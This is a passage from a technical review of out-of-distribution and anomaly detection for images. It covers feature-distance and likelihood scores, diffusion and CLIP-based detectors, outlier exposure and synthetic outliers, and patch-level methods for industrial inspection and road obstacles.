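Distance scores can also be computed without class labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single Gaussian to all the normal images and scored each image by its distance from the mean. This method may treat the empty space between two classes as normal, but with the large version of DINOv3 it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for the small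 version. They first shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels so that the detector could not rely on differences in resolution.

Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same features. On 200 ImageNet classes with near-OOD outliers, the two detectors' average AUROCs differed by 0.093 with the small DINOv3 and 0.005 with the large one. They concluded that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve.

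This does not hold for harder outliers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. With features from the largest DINOv3 model, FPR95 was 93% for plain Mahalanobis and 64% for a version that combines the relative score with unit-length features. With DINOv2, all four Mahalanobis variants had an FPR95 of about 70%, within a percentage point of each other. A developer who switches to a foundation model therefore still has to compare detectors.

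It is also unclear whether to fine-tune the foundation model on the normal images. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 features and got an average FPR95 of 29% on four common outlier sets for ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning made the results worse on three of the four. But in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues on 14 other outlier sets, the fine-tuned classifier EVA02-L had an average FPR95 of 21%, compared with 28% for frozen DINOv3, a model about 20 times as large. These two averages use the best detector for each model and data set, which a user could not know in advance.

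Detectors that use a classifier's outputs can also benefit. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trained three kinds of final layer on frozen DINOv3 features. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 between 0.8% and 3.2% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the outliers.

Using separate features has two drawbacks in deployment if the system's own classifier does not use the foundation model. The detector does not use anything the classifier computes, so it may accept an image that the classifier handles badly. The system also has to run a second, often larger, network on every image.

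### Estimating how probable an image is

Some generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training set, can also compute a likelihood p(x) for any image. Strictly speaking, this is a probability density, and it can be compared between images. The obvious outlier score is

S(x) = −log p(x)

Scoring images by their likelihood under a generative model requires no labels or classifier, but it can fail completely. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The same happened when models trained on clothing were tested on handwritten digits, and when models trained on faces were tested on house numbers. In more recent tests by Barkley and colleagues, the likelihood from a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.09 on CIFAR-10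 against house numbers, far worse than guessing.

Image complexity is one explanation for the reversal. Much of an image's likelihood depends on how easily the model can predict each pixel from its surroundings, and this is easy in a picture of a house number because most of it is smooth colour. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that their models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what the images show. For one family of models, they showed that the means and variances of the data help explain the reversal. For example, if a Gaussian is fitted to data with a variance of 4, new data with the same mean and a variance of 1 will cluster near its peak and get higher likelihoods, on average, than the original data.

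One correction subtracts the image's compressed file size from −log p(x), to offset the low values that simple images get. It does not always help. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) applied it to a diffusion model on 12 pairs of data sets, and the average AUROC fell from 0.584 to 0.576.

The second explanation, based on typical sets, is that in high dimensions the point with the highest density can be very unlike any point the distribution produces. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value independently followed a standard Gaussian, the point with the highest density would be all zeros, yet almost every sample would lie about 55 units (√3072) away from it. An all-grey image could therefore have a very high likelihood and still be an obvious outlier. For this reason, typicality tests flag images whose likelihood is unusually low or unusually high.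 They cannot separate outliers from normal images when the two have similar likelihoods.

A third possibility is that the models simply estimate the density badly. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, and what happens far away from them depends on the design of the model. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for one type of model, the CIFAR-10 reversal would occur whatever values training gave to its parameters. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) proposed training several models and penalising images on which they disagree:

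S(x) = −mean[log p(x)] + variance[log p(x)]

This catches errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that all the models share.

A more basic difficulty would remain even with a perfect model, because density depends on the coordinates. If a transformation stretches the space around one point tenfold, the density there falls to a tenth, although the image is the same. The transformation can therefore change which of two images has the higher density. Järve and colleagues proved that ranking images by density gives the best possible AUROC if the outliers are spread evenly over the space, but there is no reason to expect outliers to be spread that way over pixel values.

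Järve and colleagues computed likelihoods from a classifier's features instead of from image pixels. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD outliers, their method reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for nearest neighbours. On 200 ImageNet classes it reached only 0.52, while a simple Gaussian on the same features reached 0.71. Their more complex density model had probably not learned the more varied data well enough, so density can still be hard to estimate when using features.

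### Diffusion-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and most recent detectors use this ability instead of the likelihood. The basic version adds noise to an image, uses the model to restore the original, and measures the error. A model trained only on normal images should restore those best.

Some outliers are easier to restore than normal images. In a simple example, every normal image is a single number, either −1 or +1, and an outlier is 0. After heavy noise, the model cannot distinguish which normal value it started from, so it outputs a value close to 0. The error is then about 1 for the normal images and almost nothing for the outlier. With less noise, the model can identify the right normal value, and the outlier has the larger error again. Javid and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The difference in average error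 between outliers and normal images is the sum of two terms. One reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The other reflects how hard each is to restore, and it can be negative enough to make the total negative.

Their detector, DUO, also measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. In the example, the model's guess changes fastest around 0, where it switches from one normal value to the other, so the outlier stands out even though its error is small. DUO is tuned on normal images alone, with rotated and flipped copies standing in for outliers.

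Across the 12 pairs of data sets, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the next best method, EigenScore. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while EigenScore takes 9.5 seconds and another diffusion detector, LMD, takes more than three minutes. But DUO's results are uneven, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.66 against CIFAR-10 and 0.54 against faces.

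Published results for the same detector can differ widely, so comparisons among these methods need caution. The table gives AUROCs from two 2026 papers for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

| Detector | What it measures | Barkley and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | −log p(x) | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| WAIC | Likelihood, with a penalty for disagreement | 0.143 | 0.760 |
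| Typicality test | Distance from the usual likelihood | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| DoSE | Whether several model statistics are typical | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| DDPM-OOD | Restoration error | 0.390 | 0.944 |

The best detector differs between the two columns. The data sets are the same, so the differences presumably come from how each group trained or implemented the models.

Frozen features currently look like the stronger choice for ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the label-free Mahalanobis detector reached 0.97 with a single pass through DINOv3, while DUO reached 0.88 with 197 evaluations of its network. The figures come from different test set-ups, and DINOv3 was trained on far more images. Javid and colleagues point out that DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the normal data, which is a problem when such data are scarce. With enough normal data, DUO could still suit specialised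 images that differ greatly from those a foundation model was trained on.

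## Detectors that use class names, example outliers or unlabelled images

Distance and density scores use no information about what the outliers might be. Developers can supply such information by describing classes in words, training on example outliers, or collecting unlabelled images from where the system will run.

### Matching images to class names

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that an image and its own text get similar lists. CLIP measures similarity by the cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries after both lists are scaled to unit length. The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but in CLIP it is typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and about 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

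A user can turn CLIP into a classifier without any training images. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a lion", and CLIP assigns an image to the class with the most similar sentence. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, built an outlier score on this called maximum concept matching, or MCM:

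S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the image's similarity to the sentence for class i, and τ is a temperature, usually 1. The formula is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits.

Softmax often worsens detection with an ordinary classifier, but it improves detection with CLIP. Suppose a normal image has a similarity of 0.26 to its own class and an average of 0.15 across all classes, while an outlier has a top similarity of 0.25 and an average of 0.22. The top similarities are nearly the same, but at τ = 1 softmax acts like ODIN's temperature step and responds to the gap between the top similarity and the average, which is 0.11 for the normal image and 0.03 for the outlier. Ming and colleagues proved that softmax cannot increase the share of accepted outliers if an outlier's similarities below the top one are close together and the temperature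 is high enough. With ImageNet as the normal data, softmax cut average FPR95 from 69% to 43%. With 196 car models as the normal data and scenery, textures and wildlife as the outliers, FPR95 was below 0.1% both with and without softmax.

On ImageNet, MCM also did much better than the plain Mahalanobis detector on CLIP's image features, with an average AUROC of 0.91 against 0.73. That comparison predates Müller and Hein's finding that Mahalanobis distances work better on features scaled to unit length, so the gap may be smaller with scaled features. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) also reports an advantage for language-based detectors over image-only ones.

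MCM is practical for a camera-trap project because users can add a species just by typing its name. But, as with the maximum softmax probability, confusion between two known classes raises the outlier score.

### Negative names

MCM compares an image only with the known classes. NegLabel, from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, also compares it with thousands of names of other things. It computes the known classes' share of the total similarity:

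R(x) = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s/τ))

The outlier score is S(x) = 1 − R(x). With a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.2 in similarity becomes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The formula sums over all the known classes, so confusion between two of them, such as leopard and cheetah, does not raise the score.

The following example uses invented similarities. The known classes are "leopard" and "lion", and the negative names are "suitcase" and "ladder". The last column adds "caracal", a smaller wild cat, to the negative names.

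| Picture | Leopard | Lion | Suitcase | Ladder | Caracal | Score without "caracal" | Score with "caracal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Rucksack (outlier) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Caracal (outlier) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

For the rucksack, the four terms are e¹⁹, e¹⁸, e²² and e¹⁵. The known classes contribute about 6% of the total, so the score is 0.94. "Suitcase" is the wrong name for a rucksack, but it is closer than the name of either cat. The caracal scores almost zero until its own name is on the list. Adding that name also raises the leopard's score slightly.

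Jiang and colleagues take candidate negative words from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a database of English words. They keep the 10,000 candidates least similar to the known class names. When measuring each candidate's similarity, they ignore the closest 5% of class names so that one odd class cannot rule out useful words. They split the chosen words into 100 groups, compute the score for each group and average the results, which reduces the error when a normal image happens to match a negative word.

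A simple model shows why using many names helps. Suppose each name matches a normal image with probability 0.02 and an outlier with probability 0.05. With 100 independent names, the expected numbers of matches are 2 and 5, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2, so the counts for normal images and outliers often overlap. With 10,000 names, the expected numbers are 200 and 500, with standard deviations of only 14 and 22, so the counts almost never overlap. But real names are not independent, because many have similar meanings, and the best candidates are added first, so adding too many names can make detection worse. FPR95 on ImageNet was 36% with 1,000 names, 25% with 10,000 and 32% with 50,000.

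The 25% compares with 44% for MCM in the same tests, and the improvement varied widely by type of image. FPR95 fell from 32% to 2% on photographs of plants, which are rare among ImageNet's classes, but only from 59% to 44% on textures.

The result also depends on choices that are hard for a user to make in advance. Using titles of English Wikipedia articles instead of WordNet words gave an FPR95 of 48%, worse than MCM. Prompt wording also mattered, with an FPR95 of 25% for prompts in the style of "The nice lion", 37% for "A photo of a lion" and 54% for "A dark photo of a lion". Jiang and colleagues compared these options on the same outlier sets as their main result, so the 25% is probably optimistic for new data.

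A more basic weakness is that NegLabel is designed to pick words far from the known classes. It would discard "caracal" from the example above, even though the detector needs that name. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models on the look-alike images of Fi-ImageNet-1k and found an average FPR95 of 75% with WordNet names and 14% with the outliers' true names.

### Names from a language model

One response is to ask a language model which outliers are likely. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their method EOE and use one of three prompts:

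- For outliers unlike the known classes, the model sorts those classes into broad categories, then names things that look like the categories but are unrelated to them.
- For look-alikes, it names three visually similar things for each known class.
- For close relatives, such as other bird species, it lists members of the same group that are missing from the known classes.

EOE then computes a softmax over all the names, known and negative, and penalises a strong match to a negative one:

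S(x) = β · max_negative p − max_known p

with β = 0.25. The names need not be right. In one test the language model suggested "submarine", and CLIP matched pictures of steam locomotives to it, which was enough to flag them.

On ImageNet, EOE had an FPR95 of 30%, compared with 43% for MCM. Its advantage was less consistent when the outliers resembled the known classes. When Cao and colleagues treated half the classes in a data set of cars as known and the rest as outliers, EOE had an FPR95 of 77%. This was better than MCM's 84% but worse than the 72% achieved by scoring each image on its largest similarity to a known class name. With birds, even using the true names of the outlier species only reduced FPR95 to 61%, so CLIP's features also limited detection there.

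Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a language model with knowledge of the known classes, which could be a problem for specialised parts or newly described species. The user must also guess which kind of outlier to expect to pick a prompt, although the first prompt still beat MCM in most of their tests.

Later work changes where the negative names come from or avoids them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) includes the image when prompting a multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text) for look-alikes. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to generate candidate names, keeps those least similar to the known classes, and applies them to object detection. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) uses no negative names and trains on normal images to match each image more closely with its text.

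Most of these detectors use CLIP. Miyai and colleagues caution that softmax-based scores cannot be carried over directly to models such as SigLIP, which is trained to judge each image-text pair separately. Rozumnyi and colleagues nevertheless applied the NegLabel ratio to SigLIP 2 and got better results than with CLIP.

### Asking a multimodal model directly

Instead of computing similarities, a developer can show the image to a multimodal model and ask whether it belongs to any of the listed classes. This needs no negative names, and the model can also name the unfamiliar object. But yes-or-no answers can't be ranked, so the developer has no threshold to adjust unless the model also outputs a confidence score.

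*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that models asked to choose from a list of classes sometimes give an answer outside the list even when the image belongs to a listed class, so such an answer is not a reliable sign of an outlier. Replacing each of these answers with the closest listed class raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OV, an open model, from 53% to 63% on corrected ImageNet labels. At least a tenth of these normal images must therefore have received an answer outside the list, and a detector that flagged every such answer would have wrongly flagged them as outliers. The same correction added only 0.2 points for InternVL3.5, so the problem varies greatly between models.

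Other recent tests measure whether models can identify what unusual images contain, which is related to flagging the images as unusual but easier to score. *OODBench* (2026) uses questions of the form "Does this image contain a dog?" GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 26% less accurate on the hard unusual images than on normal ones. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised the accuracy of Gemini and two InternVL models by about 10% on the hard images but lowered it by 2–3% on easier ones.

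Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images covering 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on a harder subset, and newer models were not necessarily better. A model that fails to recognise an object could still notice that the object is not on the list of class names, so these results don't measure how often the models detect outliers, but they suggest caution about relying on a model's answer alone. To build Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4's description of each image as one of five kinds of evidence and left the decision to human annotators.

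### Outlier exposure

If developers have pictures of things the system should reject, they can train the classifier on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019). The training loss has two parts:

L = mean over normal images of [−log p_y] + λ · mean over example outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

The first part is the usual classification loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The second is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 adds 2.03 to the second part, while one with three equal probabilities adds 1.10. Training therefore lowers the top probability on the example outliers, and is meant to lower it on other kinds of outliers too. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts relative to the first.

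Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took their example outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing images in the CIFAR classes, and tested on other data sets. The average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.89 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.73 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

These conditions were favourable because the CIFAR images came from the same collection as the example outliers, so the two sets differed mainly in what they showed. A camera-trap project that used holiday photographs as outliers might get a detector that separates camera-trap pictures from other pictures. It would probably reject a picture of a beach but accept one of an unfamiliar antelope taken by the same camera. Useful example outliers have to share the camera, lighting and background of the normal images, and projects often lack such pictures.

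### Synthetic outliers

Virtual outlier synthesis, or VOS, makes example outliers from the normal data. It was published in 2022 and works on features, so it never has to produce a picture. As Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, describe it, VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class during training and samples points from its low-probability edges. It then adds a loss that teaches the network to separate the two groups by their energy E:

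L = mean over normal images of [−log q(E)] + mean over synthetic outliers of [−log(1 − q(E))]

where q(E) is the probability, computed from the energy, that the features are normal.

VOS relies on each class being roughly Gaussian. If a class has a curved or elongated shape, some synthetic outliers will land among normal images and others where no real image would be. Lu and colleagues describe two successors that avoid this assumption. NPOS estimates density without assuming a fixed shape and starts from normal images at the sparse edges, while HamOS generates a chain of points guided by distances to the nearest normal images.

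Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, using a fine-tuned CLIP for all of them. VOS had an average FPR95 of 41%, slightly worse than the plain energy score's 40%, and NPOS had 38%.

Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, GCOS, controls both the direction and the distance of the synthetic outliers:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary least.
2. Set aside a calibration set of normal images and compute their Mahalanobis scores. Record the 95th and 99th percentiles.
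3. Start at a class mean and move along a low-variance direction until the score lies between those percentiles. Use that point as an outlier.
4. Add a loss whenever a normal image's outlier score is not lower than a synthetic outlier's by at least a set margin.

In a class whose two features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a point at distance a from the mean along the second feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of a²/0.25. If the two percentiles are 6.0 and 9.2, GCOS places its outliers along that feature between 1.22 and 1.52 from the mean. At the same distances along the first feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be below 0.6, well inside the class. The upper limit excludes outliers that are too easy for the network to learn anything from.

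Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on outliers from the same field as the normal images. Their comparison includes Dream-OOD and its successor NCIS, which both generate whole images with a diffusion model. Dream-OOD does this by altering the text description of a class. The table gives AUROCs.

| Normal images | Outliers | No outlier training | VOS | Dream-OOD | NCIS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
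| Digits, each in a fixed colour | Digits in swapped colours | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.995 |
| Some dog breeds | Similar breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.790 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Undamaged products | Damaged products | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Retinas graded for diabetic disease | Retinas with other diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.753 | 0.792 |

GCOS did better than training without outliers on all four problems, though NCIS beat it on damaged products. VOS made detection much worse for damaged products, as Dream-OOD did for dog breeds. Synthetic outliers in the wrong place can therefore make detection worse, and a developer without real outliers has no direct way to check whether they have.

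The size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table, because the classifiers behind the maximum logit and energy baselines were probably not trained in the same way. The two methods usually give similar results, but on the dog breeds the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.88 for energy without outlier training.

### Unlabelled images from deployment

A system in use collects images of exactly the kind it needs to judge. They come from the right cameras and include real outliers, but nobody has marked which ones those are. WOODS, from Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues' *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), models them as a mixture:

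P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

WOODS trains the network on labelled normal images and on unlabelled images that mix normal ones with an unknown share of outliers. The network learns to flag as outliers as many of the unlabelled images as possible, while flagging no more than a set share of the labelled images, such as 5%, and keeping its classification error on them low.

The first limit makes this work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled images are outliers and the other 900 come from the same source as the labelled images. A detector that flags 5% of the labelled images will flag about 45 of those 900, so it can flag many more unlabelled images only by finding the outliers.

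The assumption fails if the normal images have changed since the labelled set was collected. When there is fog, for example, the detector can meet its objective by flagging every foggy zebra. SCONE, from Bai, Canal and colleagues' *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), adds a third part to the mixture for known classes under changed conditions. It requires the energy of the labelled images to be below the detection threshold by a margin. A foggy zebra, whose energy is likely to be somewhat higher than a clear one's, can then stay below the threshold and still receive the right label. SCONE has no labels for the foggy images, so this depends on new conditions changing the energy less than new classes do.

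SAL, short for "separate and learn", first picks out likely outliers and then trains on them. Du, Fang and colleagues describe it in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024):

1. Train a classifier on the labelled normal images and compute ḡ, the average gradient of its loss. The gradient records how each weight would have to change to reduce the loss.
2. For each unlabelled image, take the classifier's own prediction as the label and compute the gradient gᵢ.
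3. Find the direction v in which the differences gᵢ − ḡ are largest overall.
4. Score each image by ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)² and treat those above a threshold as candidate outliers.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled normal images from the candidates.

The theory gives upper bounds on the share of normal images that end up among the candidates, the share of outliers that the filter misses, and the error of the final detector. These bounds are small if the first classifier fits the normal data well, there are enough images of both kinds, and the gradients of the mixture differ sufficiently from those of normal images. The bounds hold with high probability, but they contain constants that a user would not know. They therefore explain when the method should work, but can't be used to predict its error rate for a particular camera.

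The bound on missed outliers weakens as outliers become rarer. A filter might select 5% of normal images and 90% of outliers as candidates. If 10% of 10,000 unlabelled images are outliers, it selects 900 outliers and 450 normal images. If only 1% are outliers, it selects 90 outliers and 495 normal images, so most of the candidates used to train the second classifier are normal. Published tests of WOODS and SAL commonly use 10% outliers, far more than many deployed systems would see.

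The main tests also take their outliers from the same source as the outliers in the training mixture. This setup matches a camera that keeps photographing the same stray goats, but the guarantee does not cover an animal that first appears after training. A developer can retrain the detector on newer images, and some detectors update continuously while in use.

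## Finding the unusual region within an image

The detectors described so far give each image a single score, which works best when the outlier fills much of the picture. A scratch on a metal part or a box on a road may cover less than 1% of the image. Classifiers usually average their features over the whole image, so a small outlier barely changes the result. Suppose a network divides a photograph of a part into 784 patches, and a scratch raises one feature by 10 in eight of them. The average rises by only 80/784, or about 0.1. If the average normally varies by 0.3 between undamaged parts, this rise is too small to detect, although the eight patches would stand out individually.

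Users also need to know where the outlier is. A car has to steer around an obstacle. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a report on the VAND 3.0 inspection contest, points out that a factory can use the position of a defect to trace its cause. Region-level methods therefore produce an anomaly map, which holds an outlier score for every patch or pixel.

The contest report sorts inspection methods into memory-bank, reconstruction and teacher-student methods. All three learn from normal images only, because a factory has plenty of good parts to photograph but cannot list every possible defect in advance.

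### PatchCore

PatchCore applies nearest-neighbour scoring to patches instead of whole images. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, describe these steps:

1. Run images of normal parts through a frozen ImageNet network and take the features from its middle layers. The last layers have lost fine detail and are specialised to ImageNet's classes.
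2. Average each patch's features with those of the patches around it, and store the results in a memory bank.
3. Thin the bank by repeatedly choosing the patch that lies farthest from all those already chosen, until the bank reaches a set size, such as 1% of the original.
4. Score each patch p of a new image by its distance to the nearest patch m in the thinned bank M. The largest of these distances gives the score for the image:

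s(p) = minₘ ‖p − m‖

S(x) = maxₚ s(p)

PatchCore also raises the image score somewhat if the nearest stored patch is itself rare among normal parts.

Thinning matters because 200 to 300 training images produce about 200,000 patches, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). A random sample would be simpler but could lose rare normal patches. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patches show plain metal and ten show a stamped serial number. A random 1% sample has a 90% chance of missing all ten, and every serial number would then look like a defect. PatchCore's rule would pick a stamped patch first or second, because stamped patches lie far from the plain ones.

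Choosing patches this way is slow for large data sets because it requires many distance calculations. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) processes the patches in chunks and merges the results, so they never all have to be in memory at once.

PatchCore's main weakness is that it judges patches almost independently. A bottle of orange juice with a cherry label contains only normal-looking patches, but the combination is wrong. Researchers call this a logical anomaly, as opposed to a structural one such as a dent. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports PatchCore's AUROC on logical anomalies in five products, including 0.93 for juice bottles but only 0.56 for bags of screws.

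Specialised methods do better on these anomalies but can be fragile. CSAD, for example, averaged 0.98 over the five products but fell to 0.68 when imaging conditions changed. In the same paper, a model trained on synthetic anomalies fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, even though it had not been trained on the kinds of change in the test.

### Reconstruction and teacher-student methods

A reconstruction method works like the diffusion-based detectors described earlier, but the network compresses and rebuilds an image instead of removing noise. The anomaly map is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image at each pixel.

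A network that compresses the image too little also copies scratches, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image disappears, while one that compresses too much blurs edges and printed text, which causes false alarms on good parts. *SwinAD* (2026) rebuilds a network's features instead of the pixels, and reached an AUROC of 0.994 on MVTec AD, the best-known inspection benchmark. INP-Former, which several recent contest entries build on, extracts typical normal patterns from the test image and rebuilds the image from them.

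Teacher-student methods use two networks. The teacher already produces useful features for many kinds of images, and the student learns to copy those features on normal parts only. On a defect, the student has had no practice and its output should differ from the teacher's:

s(p) = ‖T(p) − U(p)‖²

where T(p) and U(p) are the teacher's and the student's features for patch p. The method misses a defect if the student has learned to copy the teacher on unfamiliar surfaces too.

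EfficientAD, which is built to process an image in milliseconds, counters this by penalising strong student outputs on unrelated photographs during training. It also adds a small reconstruction network that learns the layout of the whole part. Comparing the student's output with this network's output can reveal a missing or misplaced component. Codesota (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists EfficientAD's AUROC on MVTec AD as 0.991. The student still learns what is normal from the training images, so a change of lighting can make good parts look defective.

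### From MVTec AD to harder inspection tests

MVTec AD contains 5,354 images of 15 products and materials, with every defect outlined by hand. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.996 on it in 2021, and the VAND 3.0 report describes the data set as nearly perfectly solved.

These figures only measure whether a method ranks defective images above good ones. To measure how well it locates defects, researchers often use AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve. At each threshold, they compute the share of each defect's pixels that the method flags, then average these shares over all defects. They plot this average against the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged, and take the area under the curve up to a limit on that second share, commonly 30%.

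AU-PRO gives every defect equal weight. If a map flags all of a 900-pixel stain and none of a 100-pixel scratch, it covers 90% of the defective pixels, but the average overlap per defect is only 50%. On MVTec AD, the best methods now differ by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO. One of them, the teacher-student method in *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026), reached 95.6%.

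High scores on MVTec AD depend partly on the plain backgrounds of its photographs. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced these backgrounds with random textures, and the scores of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images of eight products. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. The methods they tested averaged below 60% AU-PRO. The researchers keep the correct answers for the main test images private, and contest entrants in 2025 could submit only two sets of results a week, which made it harder to tune a method to the test.

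The contests on this data set rank methods by pixel-level F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels flagged):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Approach | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Memory bank | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | Teacher-student | 15.4% | 8.0% |
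| SuperAD (2025) | Memory bank with DINOv2 | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | Mainly reconstruction | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | Memory bank with DINOv3 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore's maps may still be useful despite its score of 3.7%, because F1, unlike AUROC and AU-PRO, requires a fixed threshold, and a poor choice can ruin the result. Even on the original MVTec AD, *Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining* (2026) found that PatchCore's maps had an F1 of 14% with a common threshold of three standard deviations above the mean, and 52% with a better way of turning them into outlines.

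*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer et al., 2026) descends from PatchCore, so its result suggests that the basic idea still works with better features and more careful processing. It cuts each image into overlapping tiles and randomly brightens or darkens the training images by up to 20% to prepare for new lighting. To set the threshold, it compares held-out normal images with the memory bank, takes the 95th percentile of the distances and multiplies it by a fixed factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. It then closes small gaps in the flagged regions.

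SuperADD's F1 varied widely between products, with 88% on fabric, 26% on wall plugs and 12% on cans. Changed lighting reduced the score on cans to 0.4%. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often fails to detect very thin scratches, single hairs and missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial.

VAND 3.0 also tested detection of logical and structural anomalies with only one to eight normal images per product. The winner combined several foundation models and reached an image-level F1 of 93.6%. A random detector scored 77.3% because most of the test images contained an anomaly, so the winning score is less impressive than it looks.

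### Obstacles on the road

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The network computes logits for each pixel, so the outlier scores used for whole images can be applied to individual pixels. With the maximum logit score, for example, a box on the road should appear as a bright patch in the anomaly map, because its pixels produce low logits for every known class. The maximum softmax probability is less suitable because it also gives high outlier scores along the borders between known objects, where the probability is split between two classes. Some newer networks predict a mask for each object or surface instead of classifying each pixel separately. A detector can then flag the pixels that no known class's mask covers, which tends to give cleaner outlines.

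False alarms are a serious problem when obstacles are small. A 2,048 by 1,024 photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, and a 40 by 40 obstacle covers 1,600 of them. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the normal pixels flags about 21,000, or 13 times the area of the obstacle. AUROC would hardly reflect these false alarms, so road benchmarks also report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall.

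*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main benchmarks. Lost and Found (2016) contains real photographs of small objects on roads. Fishyscapes (2019) contains both real photographs and synthetic images made by pasting unfamiliar objects into street scenes. Pasting makes it easy to produce many test cases, but a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead of the object.

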